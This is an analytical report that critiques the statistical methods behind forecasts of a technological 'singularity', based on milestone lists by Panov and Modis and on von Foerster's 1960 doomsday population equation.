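This is Korotayev's differential equation, with C equal to 1/b.

Bellina and colleagues use this derivation and suggest why the rate might depend on the number of milestones. In their model, new milestones come from combinations of existing ones. A set of n elements has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so each new element roughly doubles the number. Large combinations are less likely to succeed than small ones in the model, which reduces the factor from 2 to 1.67 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 1.84 for Panov's. The rate still grows exponentially with n and hyperbolically with time.

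The model is a neat way to get a hyperbola but weak evidence about history. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they allow every possible combination. This is plausible for inventions, but it is hard to see what it would mean to combine the extinction of the dinosaurs with the fall of Rome.

They also argue that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous, and that a model with separate steps never becomes infinite at a finite date. The second claim is true if every step lasts the same number of years. But their forecast of future milestones steps from one milestone to the next, and each gap is about two thirds as long as the one before. Gaps that shrink this way add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would still fit before a definite date.

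If each milestone multiplies the rate by α, each gap is shorter than the last by a factor of α. Then b = ln α, and the numerator, C, is 1/ln α. A list that divides the same history into more milestones therefore has a smaller α and a larger C.

Korotayev reports an example of this from Leonid Grinin, one of his regular co-authors, whose list of technological transitions has almost twice as many entries since the start of agriculture as Panov's. The shrinkage factor is about 2.7 on Panov's list and about 1.6 on Grinin's, so the formula gives a numerator of roughly 1 for Panov's list and roughly 2 for Grinin's. Korotayev counts the similar numerators of his two fits, 2.1 and 1.9, as part of their striking agreement, but the similarity mostly reflects that Modis and Panov divided history about equally finely.

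The numerator also depends on whether each rate is dated to the start of the gap, as Korotayev does, or to the middle. Using the middle makes the time remaining half a gap shorter, which lowers the numerator by exactly 0.5 if the singularity date stays the same. It would be about 1.55 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 1.39 for Panov's. Alexey Fomin, who helped Korotayev with some of the calculations, also found that using the middle brings the numerator for Panov's list closer to 1 than to 2. Korotayev remarked that Kurzweil's textbook hyperbola, 1/x, needed only a 2 in place of the 1, but that 2 depends more on how he dated the rates than on history.

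Lecture slides by Korotayev simplify the fitted curves to C/(t* − t), dropping the exponents of 1.003 and 1.01 but keeping the numerators of 2.054 and 1.886. For Panov's list, this raises the curve by 4 per cent in 1950 and by 25 per cent at the origin of life. Refitting the curves with the exponent fixed at 1 and the singularity dates unchanged gives numerators of about 1.97 and 1.7, which are further apart than those on the slides. The slip does not affect the singularity dates, which come from the original fits.

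Others besides Korotayev and Kurzweil disagree about what "exponential" means. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book, the historian Michael Bess takes what he understands to be Kurzweil's reasoning to its conclusion. He assumes that technological progress doubles in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5, so that the fifteenth doubling takes about eight hours. Bess blames this absurd result on "the nature of exponential trends". But growth is hyperbolic, not exponential, when each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and all of the doublings in his example fit into 28 years.

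The mistake is easy to make, because exponential growth can also look like a series of halving periods at first. Suppose the rate of progress doubles every ten years from 2000, close to Kurzweil's estimate. Progress worth twenty years at the 2000 rate then takes 12.5 years. The next three periods with the same amount of progress take 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, so only the first drop is close to a halving. Bess's objection is a good one against anyone who expects a hyperbola to continue up to its singularity date, but it doesn't refute the steady exponential that Kurzweil's figures can also describe.

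## Other dates obtained from the same lists

Korotayev obtained 2029 and 2027 from these lists, but others have calculated different dates. Panov had already obtained 2004 from his own list. Modis extended his list in two ways, one that ends around 2021 and another that never becomes infinite. Bellina and colleagues obtained 2058 and 2016 from the two lists. They all used nearly the same milestones, so most of the disagreement comes from their methods.

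### Panov's geometric series

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, assumed that the times remaining form a geometric series, in which each term is the previous one divided by a constant. His formula is

t* − tₙ = T/αⁿ,

where n is the milestone's number, counting from 0 for the origin of life, tₙ is its date, T is the length of the whole period and α is the shrinkage factor. Taking logarithms gives

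log(t* − tₙ) = log T − n log α,

so the logarithm of the time remaining falls along a straight line as n increases. Panov adjusted T, α and t* until the line fitted his dates best. The result was α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15.

Dividing 4 billion years repeatedly by 2.67 gives 1.5 billion, 560 million and 210 million years. Panov's list has 1.5 billion, 570 million and 235 million. Later steps fit less well. The eighth puts the use of fire at 1.5 million years ago, while Panov dates it to 700,000 years ago.

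The English version of Panov's list stops at 1950, but Korotayev says the calculation also included 1991. He is probably right, because an ordinary least-squares fit of the formula gives a singularity date of about 2006 with that milestone and the late 1980s without it.

Panov wrote that the formula describes the record and cannot support serious predictions about the distant future. He was more interested in the distant past, where one further step back from the origin of life implies 5 to 7 billion years of chemical evolution. The early Earth allowed less than 0.2 billion, so Panov concluded that the chemistry took place on planets around older stars and that life reached Earth from space. It seems simpler to conclude that the series does not continue beyond the dates used to fit it, and a singularity date also extends the series beyond those dates, but forward in time.

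Panov took his human milestones from periods of history defined by the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. Diakonov had already written that these periods shorten towards a "singularity of history" in the near future, and Kapitza had already proposed a factor of 2.5 to 3 for human evolution. Panov presents his value of α as a more precise confirmation of such estimates, but for the human half of the list it partly repeats them.

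Tsirel (2020), in *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз*, suggests a psychological origin for α. In his view, people confidently treat two things as different in order of size only when one is at least 2.5 to 3 times larger than the other. Geologists often rank rock formations and time periods by ratios of 2.5 to 4, and Tsirel suspects that Panov and Diakonov unconsciously did the same with history. This is plausible for Panov's list but doesn't explain Modis's, where the gaps shrink by a factor of only about 2.1. Panov also noticed that his α of 2.67 is close to e (2.718). This is probably a coincidence, since a list with more or fewer milestones would have a different α.

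Korotayev's 2017 slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, give Panov's formula with two dates, 2004 for the whole period since the origin of life and 2064 for human history since the Middle Palaeolithic, the time of the Neanderthals. The slides show no working for 2064, and it is hard to reproduce. Fitting the formula by least squares to the ten milestones in Panov's list from the Neanderthals to 1991 gives about 2026, with α near 2.4. Korotayev's later date may come from a different selection of milestones. Even in the least-squares fit, leaving out ten milestones that are all at least 400,000 years old moves the result by about 20 years.

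Other writers have sometimes overlooked how much these dates vary. Korotayev disputed a claim by Akop Nazaretyan, whose criteria Panov used to choose his milestones, that researchers agreed almost unanimously on a singularity around the middle of the 21st century. Korotayev replied that hardly anyone before him except Panov had calculated a date, and that Panov's was 2004.

### How the series and the hyperbola are related

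Panov's series and Korotayev's hyperbola are two descriptions of the same pattern. In an exact geometric series, if x years remain at one milestone, x/α remain at the next. The gap between them is

gap = x − x/α = x(α − 1)/α.

The milestone rate is one divided by the gap, so

y = [α/(α − 1)]/x.

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1 and the same singularity date as the series. Its numerator is C = α/(α − 1).

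The formula 1/ln α, given earlier, yields a smaller numerator. It applies when the number of milestones is a smooth quantity with a rate at every instant. The rate calculated from a list is an average over a whole gap, during which the smooth rate rises. Assigning that average to the start of the gap overstates the rate at that moment and makes the numerator larger.

Tsirel derived the formula for a rate dated to the middle of the gap. The result is close to the smooth numerator, which explains Fomin's value near 1.

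| Where the rate is dated | Numerator C | For α = 2.67 (Panov) | For α = 2.13 (Modis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the gap | α/(α − 1) | 1.60 | 1.89 |
| Middle of the gap | (α + 1)/[2(α − 1)] | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Smooth derivative | 1/ln α | 1.02 | 1.32 |

Korotayev dated his rates to the start of each gap, so his numerator for Panov's list should be about 1.60, but he reports 1.89. Most of the difference comes from his exponent of 1.01. With the exponent fixed at 1, the numerator falls to about 1.7. The rest comes from uneven gaps. The numerator is an average of x divided by the gap, and short gaps raise this average more than long gaps lower it, because the ratio cannot fall below 1 but can be very large when a gap is short. Between fire and standardised stone tools, for example, the ratio is 2.6.

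If Panov's dates formed an exact series, both methods would give the same singularity date. The two results, 2004 and 2027, differ only because his dates depart from such a series in ways that affect each method differently.

Panov's method uses each milestone's number in the list, so an extra entry renumbers everything after it, whereas in Korotayev's method, which uses only the gaps between milestones, it just splits one gap. Panov's line must also keep the same slope to the end, although the gaps between the human milestones shrink more slowly than those in the list as a whole. A singularity date soon after 1991 compensates for this by making the time remaining until the singularity fall more steeply over the last few milestones. The effect is similar on the Modis–Kurzweil list, where Panov's method gives about 2017, 12 years before Korotayev's date.

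The hyperbola itself still fits lists that are much more irregular. Tsirel generated artificial lists in which the ratio between neighbouring gaps varied at random, from 1.26 to 13.86 in one case. Neither the exponent nor the quality of the fit changed much. In another list, some gaps grew longer towards the present, but the exponent stayed close to 1.

Tsirel also points out that an author could choose milestones that cluster in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when railways, telephones, cars and electric light appeared. These would produce an equally good curve with a singularity that is long past. The shape of the curve is therefore poor evidence for a singularity in the 2020s, because the date depends on where the chosen milestones cluster.

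### Modis's two forecasts

In 2002 Modis used his own list to compare two futures, one in which acceleration continues and one in which it stops. He fitted exponential and logistic curves to the complexity added by each milestone, with the milestone's number on the horizontal axis. He counts the Big Bang as number 1, so the internet is number 28.

In his exponential fit, the gap between milestones shrinks by a factor of 2.13 each time. He calculated that about 25 years later, milestones would arrive five days apart. Modis (2012) wrote that the exponential pattern implies more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. This understates the problem, because the dates in his fit, counting from the internet milestone in 1995, never go past 2021.

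Even the 2021 limit depends on the starting point, because the fitted curve gives the lengths of gaps, not dates. It predicts a gap of 29 years after the 1950 milestone, but the actual gap was 45 years. Adding the predicted gaps to 1950 gives a limit of 2004, and adding them to 1900 gives a limit around 2015. The 2021 limit comes from adding the predicted future gaps to an actual date that the curve had put much too early.

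The logistic fit has no singularity date. Complexity itself follows an S-shaped curve, so the amount added by each milestone follows a bell-shaped one:

ΔC = Ma/[(1 + e^(−a(n − n₀)))(1 + e^(a(n − n₀)))].

Here ΔC is the complexity added, n is the milestone's number, n₀ is the number at which the curve peaks, a sets the curve's steepness and M sets its overall size. Modis found a = 0.77, M = 0.1375 and n₀ = 27.89, and he placed the peak around 1990. Long before the peak, each milestone adds about 2.2 times as much complexity as the one before, and long after it the amount shrinks by the same factor with each milestone.

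In Modis's units, the gap in years between milestones is one divided by the complexity added, ΔC. At its peak, ΔC is Ma/4, or 0.0266, so no gap can be shorter than about 38 years. The first five gaps after 1995 are 38, 45, 69, 124 and 245 years, and the tenth is 10,800 years. About twenty years after the original fit, Modis accordingly gave 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515 as the dates of the next five milestones.

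These lengthening gaps roughly repeat past ones in reverse order because a logistic bell curve is symmetrical. Modis inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life. But his last data point, number 27, comes just before the peak at 27.89, so all his data lie on the rising side and the falling side comes from the formula he chose.

Modis preferred the logistic fit partly because its "confidence level" was 70 per cent, against 30 per cent for the exponential. This level is how often random errors would produce a fit at least as poor if the curve were correct, not the probability that the curve is correct. Statisticians usually reject a curve only when this figure is below 5 per cent, so they would reject neither curve.

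The logistic curve lies closer to the points. Its chi-squared, a measure of misfit that accounts for the expected error in each point, is 20.2, against 28.3 for the exponential, though it has one extra constant. This would be fairly strong evidence for the logistic if the errors were well known. However, Modis estimated them from the spread between his sources, and the milestones of the past hundred years had only one source, so he arbitrarily gave them the average error. The two curves differ mainly at these recent milestones, so his preference for the logistic depends on errors he had no data to estimate.

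The dates also don't identify what will happen. Modis suggested a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering for 2033, and teleportation or the creation of life for 2078. He noted that some scientists might prefer two milestones proposed by Paul Boyer, one of his sources: the devastation of other species by human activity and the disappearance of humans.

In 2025 Modis added AI to his list as the latest milestone and moved his forecast for the next one to 2050–2052. He dates AI to 2023, 28 years after the internet, although the shortest gap his earlier curve allowed was 38 years. In the latest version, he fits the curve to human milestones alone and puts its peak around 2020 instead of 1990. The new constants allow gaps as short as 27 years and imply that the milestone after 2050 will come about 35 years later.

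In both versions, the peak falls within about five years of the latest milestone. Complexity could be peaking now, as Modis argues. The estimated peak could also depend mainly on a slight bend at the end of the data, in which case another short gap would move it again.

### Dates from the recombination model

The recombination model of Bellina and colleagues starts from the "theory of the adjacent possible", developed by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, which holds that what already exists determines what can appear next. They assume that a combination of i elements succeeds in proportion to sⁱ, where s is between 0 and 1. Adding up every possible combination of M elements gives

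s × (number of single elements) + s² × (number of pairs) + … = (1 + s)^M − 1.

Each new milestone therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + s, which is the factor of 1.67 or 1.84 given earlier.

The milestones on both lists accelerate faster than this model allows. Because s is less than 1, each new milestone can at most double the rate. On the Modis–Kurzweil list, the gap between milestones falls from 6 billion years to 45 years in 25 steps, an average factor of 2.1 per step. On Panov's list, it falls from 2.5 billion years to 41 years in 18 steps, an average factor of 2.7.

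The estimates of s are below 1 because Bellina and colleagues dated each rate to the start of its gap but used the formula for a smooth derivative. They found that each gap takes up about 51 per cent of the time remaining on the Modis–Kurzweil list and 61 per cent on Panov's. In an exact geometric series, successive gaps would then shrink by factors of 2.05 and 2.55, close to what Modis and Panov had found. The model therefore explains why a hyperbola might appear but not why these lists accelerate so fast.

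To find the singularity date, Bellina and colleagues fitted a straight line to the gaps:

gap = last gap + b × (years between the milestone and the start of the last gap),

where b is the share of the time remaining that each gap takes up. The line reaches zero at

t* = start of last gap + (last gap)/b.

For the Modis–Kurzweil list, they used a last gap of 45 years starting in 1970 and b = 0.513, which gives 1970 + 45/0.513, or 2058. For Panov's list, they used a gap of 40 years starting in 1950 and b = 0.608, which gives 2016.

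Bellina and colleagues report error margins of 17.8 years for 2058 and 2.9 years for 2016. Their stated error in b alone would move the 2058 date by little more than a year, and they do not explain the rest of the margin. The margin also does not account for their mistake of counting Modis's dates back from 2020. With the last gap starting in 1950, as Modis intended, the same calculation gives 2038. They attribute the difference from Korotayev's results to fitting techniques and newer data, but for Modis's list, 20 of the 29 years come from misreading his dates.

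The claim by Bellina and colleagues that a model with steps has no singularity does hold for equal steps. With steps of one year, the rate is

next year's rate = this year's rate + b × (this year's rate)².

The model changes the rate only once a year, each time by a finite amount, so the rate is still finite after any number of years. It can still grow very large, and with b = 0.513 it rises from one milestone a year to more than 80,000 a year in six years. In the smooth version, the rate changes continuously and would become infinite partway through a year.

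Bellina and colleagues instead forecast each milestone from the one before it. The first two gaps are 30 and 20 years, which put the next milestones in 2045 and 2065. Because 2065 is later than the singularity date of 2058, they conclude that the idea of a singularity does not apply. But the shrinking gaps add up to only 88 years, so the milestones converge on a limit of 2103. Correcting the starting year moves the two forecasts to 2025 and 2045 and the limit to 2083.

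### The dates compared

The close agreement between Korotayev's two dates depends on his method. Panov's method gives dates of 2004 and about 2017 for the same two lists. The method of Bellina and colleagues gives dates 22 years apart once the starting year is corrected. If the lists shared a well-defined singularity date, other reasonable methods should give dates about as close together as Korotayev's.

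| List | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | Korotayev's power law | 2029 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | Panov's geometric series | About 2017 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | Modis's exponential by milestone number | About 2021 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | Modis's logistic by milestone number | No singularity; next milestones in 2033 and 2078 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | Straight-line fit by Bellina and colleagues | 2058 as published; 2038 when corrected |
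| Panov | Korotayev's power law | 2027 |
| Panov | Panov's geometric series | 2004 |
| Panov | Straight-line fit by Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |
| Human history since the Middle Palaeolithic | Geometric series in Korotayev's slides | 2064 |
| Modis's 14 human milestones | Modis's logistic by milestone number | No singularity; next milestone around 2050 |

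## How precisely the data fix the date

Korotayev gives the numerators of his curves to three decimal places but no margin of error for either singularity date. The margins that Panov and Bellina et al. gave for their own dates range from 3 to 18 years. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gave a margin of 5.5 years for the date in their population equation.

Without a margin of error, it is hard to tell whether the two-year difference between 2027 and 2029 is remarkably small, or whether 2015 or 2045 would have fitted the data nearly as well. Modis and Panov published all their dates, so it is possible to estimate a rough margin. Calculations below without a cited source are this report's own.

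### The few gaps that matter

The singularity date depends on the last few milestones. Moving it from 2029 to 2049 adds 25 per cent to the time remaining after a milestone in 1950, but only 0.002 per cent to the time remaining after one a million years ago. The milestones typically lie about 20 per cent off Korotayev's curve, so a change of 20 years shows up clearly only at the end of the list.

Moving the singularity date, t*, by one year changes the logarithm of the time remaining, x, by 1/x. In a least-squares fit, the information that a gap provides about t* is therefore proportional to 1/x². On the Modis–Kurzweil list, the gap that begins in 1950 provides about 67 per cent of the information and the one that begins in 1900 about 25 per cent. The other 24 gaps provide the remaining 8 per cent, most of which comes from the Industrial Revolution.

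Each gap also implies a date of its own. On a pure hyperbola the gap equals x/C, so

t* = start of gap + C × gap.

The table applies this to the Modis–Kurzweil list with Korotayev's numerator of 2.054.

| Start of gap | Gap in years | Change in time remaining if t* moves from 2029 to 2049 | Share of the information about t* | Date implied by this gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 45 | 25% | 67% | 2042 |
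| 1900 | 50 | 16% | 25% | 2003 |
| 1775 | 125 | 8% | 6% | 2032 |
| 1461 | 314 | 4% | 1% | 2106 |
| AD 560 | 901 | 1% | 0.2% | 2411 |
| 437 BC | 997 | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | 1611 |

The fitted date of 2029 is mostly a compromise between 2042 and 2003. The gap after the Industrial Revolution happens to agree with that date but has little influence on the fit.

For Panov's list, with a numerator of 1.886, the gap from 1950 to 1991 gives 2027, exactly Korotayev's date. The gap from 1835 to 1950 gives 2052, and the gap from 1500 to 1835 gives 2132. The exact match is partly luck, because Korotayev estimated 1.886 together with an exponent of 1.01. With an exponent of exactly 1, the best-fitting numerator is 1.67, and the same three gaps then give 2018, 2027 and 2058.

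Since C is close to 2, an error of one year in the length of a gap moves the singularity date it implies by about two years. Errors of several years are likely, because most milestones are clusters of events. In his 2025 revision, Modis dates each cluster first by averaging all its events and then by averaging only the major ones. The Industrial Revolution falls in 1769 by the first method and 1800 by the second, and modern physics in 1896 or 1903. The gap between them is 127 or 103 years, which implies a singularity in 2030 or 2012.

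The end of the list is just as uncertain. Modis dates the internet to 1995. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, dates the corresponding breakthrough, the World Wide Web, to 1990. With an exponent of 1, the best-fitting singularity date for the whole Modis–Kurzweil list is about 2027. Changing only the 1995 date to 1990 moves it to about 2021.

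### Why R² is so high

Much of the apparent precision in Korotayev's R² of 0.999 comes from the way he set up the fit. He compared each milestone rate with the time remaining until the singularity, but that time includes the gap he used to calculate the rate. In 1950, for instance, the 79 years remaining consist of the 45-year gap to 1995 and the 34 years from then to 2029. In 1900, the 129 years remaining consist of the 50-year gap to 1950 and the same 79 years.

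The rate multiplied by the time remaining is therefore

x/gap = 1 + (time left after the gap)/gap,

which is always greater than 1. A point can never fall below the line y = 1/x, however irregular the list. It can rise far above the line, but only if a gap is very short compared with the time left after it. On the Modis–Kurzweil list, the product stays between about 1.3 and 3.0.

R² is also high because the rates and the times remaining span about eight powers of ten. In natural logarithms, the squared errors for 2029 add up to about 0.96, while the squared differences of the rates from their own average add up to 848. So

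R² = 1 − 0.96/848 = 0.9989.

The curve would still have an R² of 0.99 if it typically missed the rates by a factor of 1.8. If it typically missed them by a factor of 6, R² would be about 0.9, and the curve would be useless for dating a singularity to the nearest decade.

A list with no regularity beyond its general crowding towards the present would also do well. Imagine milestones scattered at random along a logarithmic scale, with as many in the last thousand years as the scale's proportions allow and no rule about the distance between neighbours. If s is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two successive times remaining, then

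gap = x(1 − e^(−s)).

For 26 random gaps over the same range as Modis's list, s averages about 0.75. The variance of the logarithm of gap/x is then about 1.1, compared with about 33 for the logarithms of the rates, so R² is about 1 − 1.1/33, or 0.97.

The actual lists are much more regular than random ones. The curve typically misses by a factor of 1.2 on Modis's list, compared with nearly 3 on a random list, so the variance of Modis's list around the curve is about one thirtieth as large. Korotayev is right that something keeps the gaps close to a constant share of the time remaining.

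The close fit could reflect a property of history or the way authors group events. Modis's cluster for 1950 contains the transistor, nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the Second World War and Sputnik. If he had counted these separately, the list would have had several very short gaps, and the fit would have been much worse. A high R² doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither explanation requires a particular singularity date.

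### How well other dates fit

Replacing 2029 with other years shows how precisely the data fix the date. The table does this with the exponent fixed at 1, as in Korotayev's simplified equation, and the numerator refitted for each date. Each error is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual rate to the rate on the curve.

| Trial singularity date | Squared errors, Modis–Kurzweil list | R², Modis–Kurzweil list | Squared errors, Panov list |
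|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.19 | 0.9986 | 0.70 |
| 2015 | 0.99 | 0.9988 | 0.61 |
| 2029 | 0.96 | 0.9989 | 0.62 |
| 2045 | 1.02 | 0.9988 | 0.72 |
| 2100 | 1.62 | 0.9981 | 1.27 |

For the Modis–Kurzweil list, 2015 and 2045 fit almost as well as 2029. Even 2100 gives an R² above 0.998, so someone who started with that date could also have reported a nearly perfect fit. Letting the exponent vary, as Korotayev did in his original fits, would make the differences in fit even smaller, because a small change in the exponent can partly offset a change in the date.

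By the usual statistical test at the 95 per cent level, a singularity date is compatible with the Modis–Kurzweil list if its squared errors are less than about 18 per cent above the minimum, which gives a range of roughly 2003 to 2058. For Panov's shorter list, the limit is about 26 per cent and the range is roughly 1996 to 2051. These ranges are approximate because the test assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when neighbouring gaps share a milestone. They also do not account for any bias in the choice of milestones.

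The ranges are about 55 years wide, so the two-year difference between Korotayev's dates is little evidence of their accuracy. Fixing the exponent at 1 widens the difference, giving best dates of about 2027 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2019 for Panov's. Two independent estimates of the same date with errors this large would fall within two years of each other about one time in twelve. Such close agreement is more likely for these two lists because their last gaps, which provide most of the information about the date, are almost the same, at 45 and 41 years.

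Korotayev is more cautious about the dates than his summary suggests. In a footnote on the year 2027, which he obtains for both Panov's list and world population, he says he would not take the similarity too seriously and sees "a very high degree of coincidence". That is reasonable, but it is in tension with the main text, where he finds the closeness of the dates "really impressive".

Bellina and colleagues call a reliable estimate of the singularity "almost impossible" because the statistical error is large and the result depends on where the data end. That error is itself hard to measure. Their published margin of 3 years for Panov's list would exclude the date Korotayev got from the same list with an equally reasonable fit.

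### What earlier observers would have calculated

Von Foerster and colleagues used three rulers to illustrate how the last observation affects the precision of the predicted date. They wrote that, with their population equation and the evidence available in each ruler's time, Charlemagne could have predicted the critical date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own margin as about 10 years.

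Bellina and colleagues repeat the example but change its meaning. In their version, Charlemagne would have expected the singularity 300 years after his time, around 1100, and Napoleon 30 years after his, in the 1830s. In the original, the figures are margins of error around the same date, 2027, so the forecast becomes more precise as that date approaches.

The margin improves less dramatically as a share of the time left until 2027. Charlemagne's 300 years are about a quarter of the roughly 1,200 that remained in his time, and Elizabeth's 110 are about a quarter of what remained in hers. Napoleon's 30 years are about a seventh, as are the 10 years that von Foerster and colleagues claimed for their own estimate.

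The table shows the same exercise for the milestones, with the Modis–Kurzweil list cut off at earlier points and the curve refitted each time with an exponent of 1. The last row adds AI in 2023, which Modis includes in his newer list. The standard errors are rough and assume the same typical miss of 20 per cent throughout.

| Last milestone included | Best singularity date | Standard error in years |
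|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, 1461 | 2072 | 270 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 2078 | 120 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 2030 | 50 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, 1950 | 2003 | 20 |
| Internet, human genome, 1995 | 2027 | 13 |
| AI, 2023 | 2043 | 9 |

The early dates do not contradict Korotayev's result. The list up to 1900 gives 2030, almost the same as the full list. But the standard error is 50 years, so the close match is an accident. Adding the next milestone moves the date back by 27 years, adding the internet then moves it forward by 24, and adding AI moves it forward by another 16.

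Whether to add a milestone is also a matter of judgement. In his earlier article on entropy and complexity, Modis argued that nothing as important as the internet, DNA or nuclear energy had appeared in the previous 25 years. He now considers AI comparable to the internet. The change is defensible, given what has happened since, but adding this one milestone moves the singularity date by more than the standard error of the original estimate.

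Cutting off the list is also a problem because people looking back from around 2000 chose all its entries, knowing which events had turned out to matter. A historian in 1775 or 1900 would have chosen other milestones, and probably more recent ones.

### Recency bias

Schmidhuber illustrates this point by imagining historians in 1525. They might have noticed that printing reached the West around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation began 24 years after that. The second gap is half as long as the first. If the pattern continued, the next gaps would be 12, 6 and 3 years, and all the remaining milestones would come before 1540.

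In Korotayev's terms, this is a hyperbola with a numerator of 2, since 1444 + 2 × 48 and 1492 + 2 × 24 both equal 1540. He found nearly the same numerator for the Modis–Kurzweil list. Two gaps are far too few to establish a curve, but they also provide most of the information about Korotayev's own date.

Schmidhuber suspects that such patterns reflect how people remember the past. He proposes that people, both in their own memories and in history books, give equal space to intervals that double in length going back in time. The period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from four to eight. People keep only a few events from each interval, so the remembered events seem to come faster towards the present. This rule would produce a hyperbola in any century, with a singularity always close to the time of writing.

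He applies the same suspicion to his own list of human history. Its intervals start at about 41,000 years before 2040 and halve each time. He measures them in lifetimes of 80 years and allows an error of about 10 per cent in each date. He warns that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the end point, so he may have noticed patterns that fit and ignored others. He adds that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary and so presumably share a similar bias.

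A forecast from 1909 gives mixed evidence. Korotayev reports that the American historian Henry Adams calculated a singularity in 1921 by one method and in 2025 by another, and remarks on how close the second date is to 2027. The first date is only twelve years after the forecast, as recency bias would lead us to expect, and there is no good reason to count one date and ignore the other.

Modis raised the same doubt about his own list in a 2012 book chapter, where he asked whether the crowding of milestones was "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the internet was. He concluded that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern. He says he kept the passage over the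 editor's vehement objections.

In 2025 he argued that the bias is limited because the most important milestones should be remembered over time. His forecasts depend mainly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and in his view that period is too short for anything so important to have been forgotten. He also thinks it unlikely that a recent milestone has gone unrecognised, since people saw the importance of the internet and AI at once.

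These are better reasons to doubt that milestones have been forgotten than to doubt that they have been exaggerated. Few people think historians have overlooked anything since 1500 as important as the steam engine. But recent events may look more important now than they will in a few centuries, and the fact that people recognized them immediately doesn't rule that out. If later historians merged the entries for 1950 and 1995 into a single computer revolution, the end of the curve would look quite different.

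The writer Kevin Kelly raised another version of the objection, about the graph itself, on his blog The Technium. He noticed that Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart stops about 30 years before the present, and argued that any function plotted on double-logarithmic axes will show a singularity at time zero, which is always "now". Kelly was right that measuring time back from the present builds a special date into the chart, but not every function would show a singularity there. A quantity that stays finite would level off as it neared the present.

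In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), Kurzweil replied to the magazine writer Kevin Drum's criticism of his charts. He explained that the plot was meant only to show past acceleration and that it is "not valid to extend the line", because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot extend into the future. Korotayev avoids this difficulty by fitting the end point instead of assuming it. This allows the test described earlier, in which recency bias alone should put the end point close to 2000.

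The test is nearly inconclusive. The year 2000 lies just outside the 95 per cent range for the Modis–Kurzweil list and inside the range for Panov's. The data lean towards a later date, but a modest delay in recognising milestones could account for that. At the rate implied by the older entries, a purely perceptual list compiled in 2000 would have had one or two milestones between 1950 and 1995. If compilers hesitate to include events from the last few decades, those milestones would be missing, and the longer final gap would make the fitted date later than the date of compilation.

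Adding AI to the list moves the best-fitting singularity date from 2027 to 2043, so the estimate gets later as the list is extended toward the present. Either recency bias or a real slowdown in the arrival of milestones would have this effect, and one more entry is too little evidence to distinguish between them.

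## The comparison with world population growth

Korotayev's third date in the late 2020s comes from world population, and it is the only one of the three that has already passed. The 1960 equation predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026, when the world had about 8.3 billion people. Korotayev never expected population to keep following the curve, so this does not contradict him. But he also uses the population date to support the dates from the two lists, which works only if population followed a single hyperbola for a long time and that hyperbola has a well-defined singularity date.

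### The equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and his co-authors Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They started from a disagreement with standard population theory, which assumes that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly at first and then level off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping its members alive, so its percentage growth rate would rise with its size:

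growth rate = a × N^(1/k),

where N is the number of people and a and k are constants. The solution is

N = C/(t* − t)^k,

which has the same form as Korotayev's curve for the milestone rate, with k in place of β.

To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They discarded any that seemed to be copied from another source and left the 1958 figure out of the fit. The least-squares result was

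N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.990,

with errors of 5.5 years in the date and 0.009 in the exponent. The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve.

With an error of 5.5 years, the singularity could fall anywhere from mid-2021 to mid-2032. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but a hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so the figure is too coarse to identify the 13th. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and it is a Friday in 2026. The choice of date was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

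The historian Alan MacEachern has looked through von Foerster's papers for signs of how much else was a joke. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, sees stagecraft throughout the article. An early plan had humanity "choke" to death on the chosen day, but the published version has the funnier image of our great-great-grandchildren being "squeezed to death". Von Foerster defended the article seriously in *Science*. He mistook one spoof letter for real criticism and wrote a withering rebuttal, which he had to revise in a hurry when he learned of his mistake.

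Von Foerster and his coauthors were serious about lowering birth rates. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, concludes from this discussion that von Foerster did not believe in the date and expected some such control to emerge. His letters are consistent with this conclusion. When a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him about unwanted pregnancies, he replied that he agreed with her completely and would use what influence he had.

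They also knew that the equation could not hold for all of the past. Extended backwards, it dates the first human to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They joked about this and added that their assumption about communication loses its meaning in the very distant past.

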